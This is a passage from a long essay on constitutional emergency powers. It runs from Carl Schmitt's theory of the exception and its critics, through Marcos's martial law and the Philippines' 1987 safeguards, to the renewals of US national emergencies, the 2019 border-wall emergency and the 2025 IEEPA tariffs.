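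This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Political Theology* that a constitution can at most indicate who may act. A defender could say that the appendix is about manageable emergencies and *Political Theology* is about total collapse. That would make the two consistent, but it would also mean that the rules Schmitt listed could govern almost every real emergency.

### Legality and Legitimacy, and what followed

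By 1932 President Hindenburg was governing by decree, and the Nazis and Communists were both large parties. In *Legality and Legitimacy*, published that year, Schmitt argued that a minority has reason to accept majority rule only if it keeps an equal chance of becoming the majority. But a party that wins power lawfully can use it to shut out everyone else, and a constitution that treats all parties neutrally has no defence. Schmitt concluded that only parties loyal to the constitution deserved the equal chance. According to Schwab, Schmitt saw no alternative that year to Hindenburg using his full powers to save the state.

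The danger was real, as the Enabling Act showed within a year. Schmitt's choice of the president to guard against it is much more doubtful, because a president who may decide which parties are enemies can shut out his rivals. To address the same problem, West Germany's 1949 Basic Law puts some principles beyond amendment and allows bans on parties that try to destroy the democratic order, but only the constitutional court can impose such a ban.

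Scholars disagree about what Schmitt wanted in 1932. Schwab presents him as trying to save the republic from its enemies. Preuß argues that Schmitt had thought from the outset that Germany should be governed by presidential dictatorship even in ordinary times. Schmitt's conduct in the Prussian case gives Preuß some support. In October 1932 he represented the national government in court in Leipzig, defending Papen's removal of the elected Prussian ministers. He described a situation close to civil war, in which armed parties each declared the others illegal, and argued that only a government independent of the parties could decide which of them were illegal. In practice, his argument helped strip power from one of the last large governments in Germany that opposed the Nazis.

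Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before 1933, but he joined the party that May. Later that year he described the Enabling Act as a provisional constitution, which in his own terms made Hitler's government a sovereign dictatorship. When the regime removed his colleague and opponent Hans Kelsen from his post, the Cologne law faculty petitioned on Kelsen's behalf, and Schmitt alone refused to sign. In 1934 he published a defence of Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. He also campaigned to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Rivals who considered him an opportunist pushed him out of his party positions in 1936, but he kept his chair in Berlin until the end of the war. He never expressed regret or held another academic post.

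Schmitt's 1922 argument has to be judged on its premises, and none of this refutes it. But this does show that his theory gives people little basis for objecting to a ruler, because if the sovereign's decision creates the normal situation, nobody can accuse him of betraying it.

### Kelsen and Heller

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution, denied that anyone could hold authority above the law. In his theory, the state is its legal order. A signature counts as an act of the German state only because some rule gives the signer that power. Someone who acts outside every such rule may have soldiers, but he has no authority, and calling him "sovereign" does not give him any. Schmitt complained that this solved the problem of sovereignty "by negating it", and asked what holds the legal order together if not somebody's command.

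In 1931 Kelsen answered Schmitt's proposal that the president should be the guardian of the constitution. He argued that nobody should judge his own case, and that the president and his ministers were among those most likely to break the constitution, above all through Article 48. He also thought that every official, from the legislator down to the judge, has some discretion, and that they differ only in how much. This is probably his best reply to Schmitt, because if all law involves discretion, discretion in an emergency cannot by itself put anyone above the law. Kelsen had less to offer on what to do when a government ignores the court.

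The Social Democratic jurist Hermann Heller agreed with Schmitt that Kelsen had left power out of his theory of law. Someone has to decide, and a rule cannot carry itself out. But Heller argued in *Die Souveränität* (1927) that power depends on law as much as law depends on power. A ruler needs thousands of people to obey him, and they obey more reliably when they believe his orders are lawful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about Schmitt's own theory, that a sovereign can suspend the law successfully only if a large or powerful enough part of society supports him.

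Heller opposed Schmitt in the Leipzig case, where he represented the Social Democrats of the Prussian parliament, and died in exile in Spain in November 1933. His theory explains, as Schmitt's does not, why the Nazis took trouble over decrees, signatures and a two-thirds vote that year. Officials were more likely to cooperate with a government that looked lawful. Unfortunately, the theory also implies that a government can secure obedience by keeping up the appearance of law.

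### Acting under the law or openly outside it

The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus developed Heller's side of the dispute in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). In his view, legality requires a government not only to have statutory authority but also to give public reasons, treat people fairly and allow independent review of its actions. Where the subject is secret, the review can take an unusual form, such as a special tribunal with security-cleared lawyers. Dyzenhaus warns about "black holes", where the law doesn't apply, and "grey holes", where a detainee has some legal protection but too little to make a difference. He considers grey holes worse because they let a government claim to be acting lawfully.

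Oren Gross, another legal scholar, thinks that stretching law to fit emergencies damages it. When courts approve an extreme measure in a crisis, they set a precedent that governments later use in calmer times. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposes that officials who believe they must break the law to prevent a disaster should do so openly. The public then decides, through elections, juries, parliament or the courts, whether to approve what they did or punish them. Officials cannot know the verdict in advance, which gives them a reason to obey the law unless the need to break it is overwhelming.

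In September 1999, Israel's Supreme Court held that the security service had no legal authority to use physical force in interrogations, but it left open whether an interrogator facing trial could plead necessity. On Gross's view, this keeps the prohibition intact and puts the risk on the official. But Dyzenhaus's side worries that an official who can expect forgiveness already has permission in effect.

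Gross's proposal resembles what the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke called "prerogative", a ruler's power to act for the public good without legal authority or even against the law. *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* argues that Locke kept prerogative, law and the people's judgment in tension, whereas Schmitt made the people's judgment part of the sovereign's decision. Gross also keeps the people's judgment separate from the official's decision, so his official, unlike Schmitt's sovereign, does not have the final say.

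The proposal works only if the public is still free to approve or reject what officials did. Lincoln sought approval from a Congress that could refuse it. After the Reichstag fire, the government arrested or silenced many of those who would have refused. Machiavelli's objection also applies, because people who have forgiven several justified breaches of the law may forgive an unjustified one. Gross replies, fairly, that courts would spread the habit faster by ruling the same acts lawful.

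### Has the exception become normal?

In *State of Exception* (2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that this debate comes too late, because emergency government has already become the usual way of governing, even in democracies. He traces this from the French Revolution through the First World War to the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects that George W. Bush authorised in November 2001. In his account, the exception is a space where the law remains formally in force but no longer protects anyone. Nazi Germany is an obvious example, because the Fire Decree stayed in force for twelve years.

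Agamben is right that emergencies last and spread, but his account is less useful for telling one from another. Ebert's nationwide emergency of 1923 ended after five months, and complaints in parliament had already restored the detainees' right to see a judge. If that emergency and Hitler's are both cases of the same exception, the theory leaves out the features a drafter most needs to know about. Agamben also doubts that a return to the rule of law is possible, so he proposes no institutions that might bring it about.

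### Posner and Vermeule: politics as the restraint

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of what Schmitt said about law but draw a far less alarming conclusion. They argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislatures and courts cannot control a modern executive in a crisis. Legislators know less than the executive and act more slowly, so they pass vague statutes that give it broad powers. Judges usually hear the case after the important decisions have been made, and they hesitate to overrule people who have better information.

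Posner and Vermeule think the executive is still restrained by politics. Presidents need votes, popularity and the cooperation of people who could obstruct them. A president nobody trusts can get little done, so he may choose to limit himself to win trust, for example by appointing members of the other party or agreeing to an independent inquiry. Posner and Vermeule also think Americans suffer from "tyrannophobia", an exaggerated fear of dictatorship. They find no good evidence that this fear prevents dictatorships, and they think it can stop a government from getting powers it needs. They take research on why democracies survive to suggest that wealth matters far more than legal checks, and rich democracies have very rarely collapsed.

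The German record supports them in part. The Reichstag had a clear legal right to revoke Brüning's decrees, but in December 1930 it chose not to, for political reasons. Germany was also in a depression and much poorer than today's rich democracies. These are serious reasons not to rely on a clause's wording alone.

But political restraint needs newspapers, opposition parties and elections that the government can lose. Emergency powers often let governments restrict these, as they did five days before the German election of March 1933. Legal rules also help political opposition to organise. If a power expires on 1 June, all opponents can see that a government still using it on 2 June is acting without authority, whereas without an end date each has to judge alone when the government has gone too far. The good record of rich democracies is less reassuring than it sounds, since it covers few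 countries over a short period and a lost democracy can take decades to recover.

### What the argument establishes

Schmitt was right that some discretion is unavoidable. A drafter who tries to list every danger will probably leave out the one that happens, and officials will then stretch the list or ignore it. Even when a measurement triggers emergency powers, someone has to take it and someone has to settle disputes about it.

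Someone must have discretion to decide about each emergency, but it doesn't follow that one person must have it for all of them. To argue that one person must, Schmitt relied on the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who thought sovereignty could not be divided. Bodin argued that if the prince had to consult the people before suspending a law, sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the people, which he thought absurd. Yet the Roman Republic divided its emergency power among several offices for three centuries. The need for speed is a better reason to rely on one person, but it applies mainly to the first hours or days.

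The argument also does not justify discretion without a time limit. Officials need discretion because nobody can know beforehand what a crisis will be like, but once it begins, people learn more about it each week. After a month, a parliament can usually look at the actual flood or uprising and decide which powers are still needed. Automatic expiry depends only on the calendar, so nobody has to foresee the emergency. Bruce Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal rests on the same idea.

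Schmitt's remaining point is that an expiry date ends an emergency only if soldiers, judges and officials stop obeying orders once it has passed, and no clause can guarantee that they will. But with a clear date, they at least know when to stop.

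## The Philippines: Marcos's martial law of 1972 and the limits written in 1987

Germany never passed the law that would have limited Article 48. The Philippines did adopt such limits, but only after Ferdinand Marcos had used a similarly short clause to stay in office twelve years past his constitutional term limit. Presidents have declared martial law twice under the new rules, in 2009 and 2017, so the country allows a rare comparison between a weak emergency clause and its repaired version.

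### One sentence on martial law

The *1935 Constitution*, which the Philippines adopted under American rule and kept at independence in 1946, dealt with martial law in one sentence. In case of "invasion, insurrection, or rebellion, or imminent danger thereof", the president could suspend habeas corpus or place any part of the country under martial law if public safety required it. The sentence set no end date, gave Congress no part in the decision and left martial law undefined. The bill of rights allowed a suspension of habeas corpus only during an actual invasion, insurrection or rebellion, but a president could rely on the martial law provision instead if the danger was only imminent.

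A separate rule in the constitution allowed Congress, in an emergency, to pass a statute letting the president issue regulations for a limited period. Marcos later made law without such a statute.

Nobody could serve as president for more than eight consecutive years. Marcos had won elections in 1965 and 1969, so he had to leave office on 30 December 1973. He could declare martial law with only his signature, but to change the term limit, three-quarters of each house had to propose an amendment or call a convention, and the voters then had to approve the result. A convention was working on a new constitution by 1972, but it was deadlocked over the president's term and powers, among other things.

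Marcos had already used the clause's milder power, suspension of habeas corpus, before he declared martial law. On 21 August 1971 someone threw grenades at an opposition rally in Plaza Miranda, Manila, and within hours Marcos suspended the writ. *The Decline of Democracy in the Philippines* (Butler, Humphrey and Bisson 1977), a report for the International Commission of Jurists, describes how the Supreme Court handled the challenge, *Lansang v. Garcia*. The justices held that they could check whether a rebellion existed, which strengthened judicial control. But they asked only whether the president had acted arbitrarily, and they accepted the mere existence of the New People's Army, a small communist guerrilla force, as proof of rebellion. Marcos lifted the suspension in January 1972, but the ruling remained as precedent.

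### Proclamation 1081

Proclamation 1081, dated 21 September 1972, put the whole country under martial law. Digest.ph's summary of *Proclaiming a State of Martial Law in the Philippines* (1972) lists its grounds: communists had landed 3,500 rifles, drawn up a plan for sabotage and assassinations, and bombed buildings around Manila, while fighting between Christians and Muslims in the south had displaced more than 500,000 people. The proclamation also relied on the Supreme Court's finding, in its lenient ruling of 1971, that a rebellion existed, using it as evidence for a far larger measure.

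Butler and his colleagues accepted that the emergency was real at the start, but they relied on the proclamation and the court rather than examining it closely. Some of the evidence for it now looks weaker. The Inquirer's timeline *September 1972* (2016) records twenty bombings in Manila between March and September, which injured more than forty people but killed perhaps only one. Senator Benigno Aquino Jr., Marcos's main rival, noted that one of the two suspects in custody was a sergeant in the national constabulary. On 13 September he told the Senate about a military plan to take control of greater Manila.

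On the evening of 22 September, gunmen fired on the convoy of the defence secretary, Juan Ponce Enrile, who escaped unhurt. Marcos called it "the last straw". Enrile said at a press conference in February 1986 that the ambush was faked, but in his 2012 memoir he called the claim that it was faked a lie. According to the Martial Law Chronicles Project, Marcos wrote in his diary that he and his staff finished the proclamation at 8 p.m. on 21 September, a day before the shooting. If so, the ambush did not cause the decision, whether or not it was genuine.

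The signing date in Marcos's diary is somewhat doubtful, since he favored multiples of seven and sources disagree about when he signed. But he had clearly been preparing for months. ABS-CBN News, in *What happened immediately after Martial Law was declared in 1972?*, cites an 8 May diary entry in which he wrote that he had told the military to update its plans and its list of people to arrest. Diktadura, a University of the Philippines history project, reports that he had also assigned an aide to work out how to govern without a Congress.

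Soldiers arrested Aquino around midnight on 22 September. By dawn they had detained about 100 of the 400 people on their list, including senators, journalists, union organisers and delegates to the constitutional convention. They also sealed newspaper offices and broadcasting stations, so most Filipinos learned of martial law only when officials went on air that afternoon. Two days later Marcos consulted two Supreme Court justices, one of whom, Fred Ruiz Castro, asked, "Is this a coup?", according to *Marcos Diary Entry, 25 September 1972* (2012).

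Congress was in recess and was due back in late January 1973. Marcos therefore had four months to make sure that it never returned.

### A constitution by show of hands

The convention approved a draft on 29 November 1972, while some of its members were in jail. Its transitory provisions let the sitting president decide when, if ever, to convene an interim legislature. They also made all his decrees part of the law of the land, to remain in force even after martial law ended.

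Marcos called a plebiscite for 15 January. Opponents sued, arguing that only Congress could call one, and on 23 December he postponed it. The justices took this to mean the matter could wait until Congress came back. On 31 December Marcos instead created citizens' assemblies, neighbourhood meetings that voted by show of hands and were open to anyone aged 15 or over. The 1935 constitution had limited voting to literate citizens aged 21 or over. In a further decree, Marcos asked the assemblies about the new constitution, continuing martial law and reconvening Congress.

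On 17 January 1973, while the Supreme Court was hearing an urgent motion in the plebiscite cases, the justice secretary called the chief justice out of the courtroom and handed him Proclamation 1102, which announced that the people had ratified the new constitution. Marcos had announced this result within two days, although counting a national vote by hand normally took about two weeks. Also on 17 January, he postponed the interim legislature indefinitely. The new constitution did not provide for the old Congress, which had been due to reconvene in less than a week.

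Josue Javellana and others asked the court to stop officials from applying the new constitution. In *Javellana v. Executive Secretary*, decided on 31 March 1973, no majority found that the assemblies had validly ratified it. The ten justices split on whether it was in force anyway. Four thought the people had accepted it, two thought it had no force, and four said they could not tell. The court concluded that there were "not enough votes to declare that the new Constitution is not in force" and dismissed the cases.

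Only four of the ten justices were willing to say that the country had a new constitution. The draft would have failed if the court had required a majority to confirm it. The court instead required a majority to reject it, so the four justices who could not tell in effect voted for Marcos. Their doubt was reasonable, since nobody can measure public consent while the army controls the press, but the government had created that uncertainty itself. The default rule decided the outcome, as it could in the hypothetical parliament of 300.

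### Keeping the decrees after martial law

The new constitution also removed the term limit. Marcos reported that 90.61 percent of voters in a July 1973 referendum wanted him to stay beyond December. When Aquino and others argued that he was no longer the lawful president, the Supreme Court rejected the claim on the basis of the constitution's transitory provisions.

In October 1976 another referendum approved amendments that created a new interim legislature but left it with little power. Under one of them, Marcos could issue decrees with the force of law whenever "in the judgment of the President" there was a grave emergency or a threat of one, or whenever the legislature failed to act adequately on any matter that he thought urgent. The amendment did not require martial law to be in force. That December, Joaquin Bernas, a Jesuit constitutional lawyer, said that authoritarian rule was "no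 longer temporary".

Butler and his colleagues considered the referendums worthless as evidence of what people wanted. Opposition leaders were in prison or afraid of being sent there, the polling booths in 1976 gave no privacy, and not voting was punishable by six months in jail. They also concluded that by 1977 only the fighting in Mindanao, the large southern island, might still justify martial law. The New People's Army had no more than 1,000 armed members, mostly confined to the mountains.

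Martial law ended on 17 January 1981, according to GMA News's *Proclamation 1081 placing the Philippines under Martial Law* (2016). Marcos could lift it because he no longer needed it. He kept the power to legislate until he fled the country in February 1986, and the Inquirer counts 2,036 presidential decrees over the whole period. Like Sulla's laws, his power to legislate would have survived any expiry date, because he had moved it into the permanent constitution.

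Some of the decrees had widely shared aims. Within five days of the proclamation, Marcos declared the whole country a land reform area, and he promised land to about a million tenant farmers. By 1975 some 200,000 had provisional titles, but progress then slowed so much that one observer thought the programme would need another sixty years. That record makes land reform a poor argument for rule by decree, and the reform also had little to do with stopping an armed rebellion.

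### The repairs of 1987

Corazon Aquino, the widow of Benigno, whom an assassin had killed in 1983, succeeded Marcos and appointed a commission to write a new constitution. Voters ratified it in February 1987. Article VII, section 18 keeps the power to declare martial law, but almost every limit in it answers something that had gone wrong under Marcos:

| The problem before 1987 | The repair in section 18 |
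| --- | --- |
| The president could act on "imminent danger" | There must be an actual invasion or rebellion, and public safety must require martial law |
| Martial law had no end date and lasted more than eight years | A declaration lapses after 60 days unless Congress extends it |
| Marcos acted during a recess and owed Congress no explanation | The president reports to Congress within 48 hours, and if it is not in session it convenes within 24 hours without a summons |
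| Congress had no power to end martial law | A majority of all members, voting jointly, can revoke it, and the president cannot overrule them |
| The Supreme Court asked only whether the president had been arbitrary, and took two years to rule on Aquino's detention | Any citizen can ask the court to review the factual basis, and it must rule within 30 days |
| Congress stopped meeting and military courts tried civilians | The constitution, the legislature and the civil courts keep working, and military courts cannot try civilians while civil courts function |
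| People spent years in jail without charge | A suspension of habeas corpus covers only rebellion and invasion cases, and detainees go free unless they are charged within three days |

The commission voted 28 to 12 against requiring the president to get Congress's agreement before the first declaration of martial law, because an armed attack might not leave enough time. Instead it used both of the default rules that the hypothetical parliament chose between. Martial law stands for the first 60 days unless a majority of Congress votes to end it, and ends after that unless a majority votes to continue it.

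Section 18 has two gaps. It does not limit how long an extension may last or how many there may be. It also makes the two houses vote as one body, in which the 24 senators are a small minority.

### Maguindanao, 2009

On 23 November 2009, gunmen working for the Ampatuan family murdered 58 people, 32 of them journalists, in the southern province of Maguindanao. The family controlled the province and had been allied with President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo. In early December she declared martial law in most of the province, on the grounds that the family's armed followers were in rebellion.

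Critics replied that resisting arrest for mass murder is not rebellion, which under Philippine law requires a political aim, such as removing territory from the government's control. A trial court later dismissed the rebellion charges. The declaration therefore probably did not meet the 1987 constitution's narrower grounds for martial law.

The other safeguards were only partly tested. Congress met in joint session to consider the declaration, but Arroyo lifted martial law after eight days, before Congress voted. She may have acted sooner because of the scrutiny, although the army had also made its main arrests by then. The Supreme Court did much worse. The constitution gave it 30 days to rule on a petition but set no consequence for missing the deadline. Citizens filed petitions within days, but the court ruled in *Fortun v. Macapagal-Arroyo* only in March 2012, more than two years later,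 and dismissed them as moot. The majority also said that the court should let Congress act first.

### Mindanao, 2017

The next declaration of martial law came in response to a real war. On 23 May 2017, fighters from the Maute group and Abu Sayyaf, both claiming allegiance to the Islamic State, seized parts of Marawi, a city on Mindanao. That night President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law for 60 days across the whole island and its surrounding region. In its first six weeks, the battle killed 418 people, including 44 civilians.

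Duterte reported to Congress on time. The House held a closed briefing of about six hours and then declared its full support. In the Senate, a resolution calling for a joint session failed by nine votes to twelve, as the Supreme Court of the Philippines recounts in *Padilla v. Congress* (2017). The court held that Congress must meet jointly only if it wants to revoke martial law, so a majority that supports the president need not hold a joint debate.

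Representative Edcel Lagman and others petitioned the Supreme Court on 5 June, and it ruled on 4 July, this time within the deadline. Eleven of the fifteen justices upheld the declaration in full, three would have confined it to a smaller area, and one would have struck it down. The ruling, *Lagman vs. Medialdea* (2017), is still the main interpretation of section 18.

The majority began by strengthening the court's role. It abandoned the view in *Fortun* that Congress must conduct its review before the court does, and it rejected the government's request that it ask only whether Duterte had gravely abused his discretion. It reasoned that such a test would severely weaken a safeguard that the drafters had added because of Marcos.

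But the test the court adopted was not very demanding either. A president needs only probable cause, meaning evidence that a rebellion is more likely than not. The court relies on the proclamation and his report to Congress for what he knew when he signed. He decides what to put in both, and the court checks whether those facts are sufficient, not whether they are accurate. Lagman had challenged five of Duterte's claims. Duterte's report said, for example, that fighters had overrun a hospital, but news reports quoted its director as saying they had brought in a wounded man for treatment. The majority treated the news reports as hearsay and held that the remaining facts were enough anyway.

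There is a good argument for some of this. A president facing an attack at ten at night cannot verify every report, and a court that struck down a declaration over one wrong detail would be dangerous. The siege of Marawi would also have met a much stricter test. But the same reasoning would protect a declaration with weaker grounds, because the judges rely on the executive to find the facts, as the court acknowledged.

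The majority was even more deferential about territory. It imagined gunmen seizing the court's own compound in Manila and raising an Islamic State flag, and concluded that the president could then place the whole capital region under martial law, since other rebels might be hiding nearby. It reasoned that rebellion and public safety have no fixed physical boundaries. That may be true, but it leaves a court no way to rule that any area is too large.

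An unlawful declaration may also have few consequences for the government. The majority added that even if it had struck the declaration down, the ruling would not have undone what officials had already done under it.

### Three extensions

Duterte asked Congress to extend martial law three times, and each time both houses agreed by wide margins:

| Vote | Extended to | House | Senate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
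| July 2017 | End of 2017 | 245–14 | 16–4 | 261–18 |
| December 2017 | End of 2018 | 226–23 | 14–4 | 240–27 |
| December 2018 | End of 2019 | 223–23 | 12–5 | 235–28 |

A power initially limited to 60 days lasted just over 31 months. Most of the senators voting were in favour each time, so the joint vote was not the cause.

The extension for 2018 is the hardest to defend. Duterte had announced the liberation of Marawi in October 2017. When he asked Congress for the extension that December, he cited the need to stop scattered rebels from regrouping, as well as attacks by the New People's Army, which the original declaration had not mentioned. Opponents argued that this brought back "imminent danger" as a ground for martial law, a phrase the drafters had deleted in 1987. They pointed out that, by the military's own figures, rebels controlled only 537 of Mindanao's 8,813 villages and urban districts,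 or about 6 percent. They also pointed out that the armed forces chief had been unable to tell the court which martial law powers he had used.

In *Lagman vs. Pimentel* (2018), the Supreme Court of the Philippines upheld the extension of martial law by ten votes to five. The government argued that remnants of the old groups were still fighting and that the same rebellion could continue under different leaders. The constitution set no maximum for extensions, and the majority declined to impose one. It also refused to consider how Congress had reached its decision. The joint session had lasted 3 hours and 35 minutes, and each member had three minutes for questions and one minute to explain a vote.

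Under the two *Lagman* rulings, when the president's allies control Congress, it is possible that nobody outside the executive checks whether the president's stated facts are true. In 2017 the court said it did not need to test the accuracy of those facts, partly because Congress could look deeper. In 2018 it declined to ask whether Congress had looked with any care.

### What the safeguards achieved

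Congress never refused or shortened an extension of martial law that Duterte requested. Nobody can prove that legislators voted out of loyalty, since Marawi had frightened people and some members surely thought martial law was helping. But a congressional veto is a weak protection against a long emergency when the president's own coalition controls it. Because each extension needed a new vote, Duterte had to give reasons in public, and the votes recorded a slow loss of support. If the required majority had risen at each renewal, that loss might have been enough to block an extension.

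The protections against turning an emergency into permanent rule held up much better. Congress and the civil courts kept working, the country held elections in May 2019, and martial law ended when Duterte let the last extension lapse. He left office in June 2022, at the end of the single six-year term that the 1987 constitution allows. The contrast with Marcos is large, but the 1987 rules may not be the only reason for it. Duterte may never have wanted to use martial law in Mindanao to stay in power, and a president who did might have treated the same rules differently.

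One of these protections is also less secure than its wording suggests. Section 18 keeps the constitution in operation under martial law, yet the majority in *Lagman vs. Medialdea* quoted with approval a list of powers that includes press censorship and presidential decrees. The majority added that the bill of rights still applies, but did not explain how a government could censor newspapers without violating it.

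### Powers outside section 18

Section 18 also lets the president call out the armed forces to suppress "lawless violence", and almost none of the new limits apply to this power. The president does not have to report to Congress, and the order has no end date. A challenger must usually show a personal injury, and the courts intervene only if the president has gravely abused his discretion or exceeded his constitutional powers.

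Arroyo tested the reach of the calling-out power in February 2006, when she declared a state of national emergency over an alleged coup plot. Police arrested critics without warrants and raided a newspaper. In *David v. Macapagal-Arroyo* the Supreme Court let her call out the troops, but held that the arrests and the raid were unconstitutional and that she could not issue decrees. A president can therefore use the calling-out power to keep soldiers on the streets without facing the limits on martial law. It does not give the president Marcos's powers of arrest and legislation, as long as the courts remain willing to enforce the difference.

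Duterte had declared an emergency over lawless violence in Mindanao in September 2016, eight months before Marawi. The Supreme Court said in 2017 that striking down martial law would not affect this emergency, which outlasted both martial law and Duterte's presidency. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the former dictator's son, lifted it in July 2023, nearly seven years after it began.

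## The United States: national emergencies that renew every year

Unlike Duterte's emergency over lawless violence, every national emergency in the United States has an end date, but presidents can renew them, and the oldest still in force began in November 1979. Congress had passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent emergencies from lasting this long.

An American emergency declaration does less than a German or Philippine one. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that it cannot suspend constitutional rights, but it unlocks powers that Congress has written into statutes in advance. She counts 137 such provisions, including some that let the president take over communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. The entrenched rules most at risk are those that give Congress control over spending, taxes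 and trade.

### The reform of 1976

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in 1933 to close the banks, and Harry Truman another in 1950 over the Korean War. Richard Nixon had added two, over a postal strike and the balance of payments. The 1976 act cancelled the powers that rested on these four and set rules for later emergencies:

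- The president must formally declare an emergency and name the statutes he will use.
- The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.
- Every six months, each house must meet to consider a vote on ending it.
- Congress could end it at any time by concurrent resolution, which takes a majority in each house and no presidential signature.

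The act does not define an emergency, so whether one exists is left to the "near total discretion of the president", according to a speaker on Lawfare's *Bob Bauer and Liza Goitein on Emergency Powers Reform*. The other rules were meant to make up for this, but all of them turned out to be weak.

### Renewal by notice

Under the 1976 act, the president alone decides whether to renew an emergency, and a brief justification is enough. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran, and the hostages came home in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November 2026, extended the emergency, now 47 years old, for another year. Its one-sentence justification is that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981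 agreements. In January 2026, the White House renewed five emergencies in a single notice (White House, 2026).

*Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, an essay by the Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko in Notice & Comment, counts 54 emergencies in force in 2026, up from 30 in 2013. Donald Trump has since declared at least one more, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* of 26 August 2026. He had declared an emergency on the same subject in May 2020, but apparently nobody renewed or formally ended it.

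Most of the 54 are sanctions programmes against foreign governments, armed groups or criminals, so the total overstates how much of American life depends on emergency powers. But it shows that the expiry date rarely ends an emergency a president wants to keep. Even a missed renewal may not matter, because a clear end date helps opponents only if somebody is watching for it. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous year's renewal had gone out early, but Trump renewed it that March anyway.

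### Reviews that nobody had to hold

Congress mostly ignored the six-monthly reviews. A company hurt by the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency behind the embargo had lapsed because neither house had met to consider ending it. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987). It held that the review let members who wanted to end an emergency force a vote, and that the emergency continued if nobody did.

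Congress's neglect therefore benefited the president. According to an older Brennan Center guide, Congress had never voted to end an emergency in more than 40 years.

### How *Chadha* raised the threshold

The strongest check in the National Emergencies Act was Congress's power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't require the president's signature. Congress lost that power because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service let him remain, but the House of Representatives overruled it using a veto written into immigration law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. That made vetoes by Congress alone unconstitutional, including the one in the act.

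In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto like any bill. If everyone votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes used to take 218 representatives and 51 senators, and now takes 290 and 67, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

Congress gave the president these powers on the condition that it could take them back by majority vote. When the Court struck down that condition, Congress left the powers in place. It could have withdrawn them or made them expire unless it approved their continued use. Neither change would have conflicted with *Chadha*, since a law can set its own end date.

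### The border wall, 2019

Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day partial government shutdown, Congress approved $1.375 billion for barriers. On 15 February 2019 Trump declared a national emergency, which let him take $3.6 billion from military construction projects. He told reporters, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2020) records only three occasions on which presidents had activated this emergency power over military construction.

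Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions:

| Date in 2019 | Vote | For–against | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 February | House, to end the emergency | 245–182 | 214 |
| 14 March | Senate, to end the emergency | 59–41 | 51 |
| 26 March | House, to override the veto | 248–181 | 286 |
| 25 September | Senate, to end the emergency | 54–41 | 48 |
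| 27 September | House, to end the emergency | 236–174 | 206 |
| 17 October | Senate, to override the veto | 53–36 | 60 |

The 1976 rule would have ended the emergency on 14 March, after 27 days. Under the rule in force since 1985, the first attempt to end it fell 38 votes short in the House, and the second fell seven short in the Senate.

Members might have voted differently if their votes had decided the matter. Twelve Republican senators voted against Trump in March knowing that he would use his veto, which made dissent easier. But nine of the twelve would have had to switch to save the emergency in the Senate, and the House would have passed the resolution even without its 13 Republican supporters.

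The courts were slow to decide whether the funding was lawful. A federal appeals court found part of it unlawful, but the Supreme Court let construction continue during the lawsuits. It never ruled on the merits, because Joe Biden ended the emergency when he took office in January 2021. Trump reinstated the emergency on his first day back in office, four years later.

Goitein considers the border wall emergency the first since 1976 that a president declared expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute. Biden tried something similar in 2022, when he relied on emergency powers to cancel student debt that Congress had declined to cancel, but the Supreme Court stopped him.

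Congress has ended only one emergency on the Brennan Center's list, the one over COVID-19, in April 2023. Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so Congress has not yet ended an emergency without the president's agreement.

### The tariffs of 2025

Most declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency over such a threat, the president can freeze foreign property, block payments and "regulate" imports, among other things. A House report from the time said that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). But presidents of both parties have used IEEPA as an ordinary sanctions law, and Congress has mostly gone along.

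No president had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs before 2025. That February, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and imposed duties on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. On 2 April he declared another over the trade deficit, which the country had run for decades, and imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. Congress has delegated parts of that power in other statutes, but with caps, required procedures or time limits. Using IEEPA allowed Trump to avoid all of these restrictions.

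The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the Canadian emergency, and 51 to 47 in October to end the one over the trade deficit. The House did not vote on either resolution that year. The act gives a House committee 15 calendar days to deal with such a resolution before members can force a vote, so the Republican majority adopted rules that stopped days from counting toward that limit. As with the Reichstag's 1933 rule on absent members, an ordinary procedural vote disabled a safeguard, though the damage here was far smaller.

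### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

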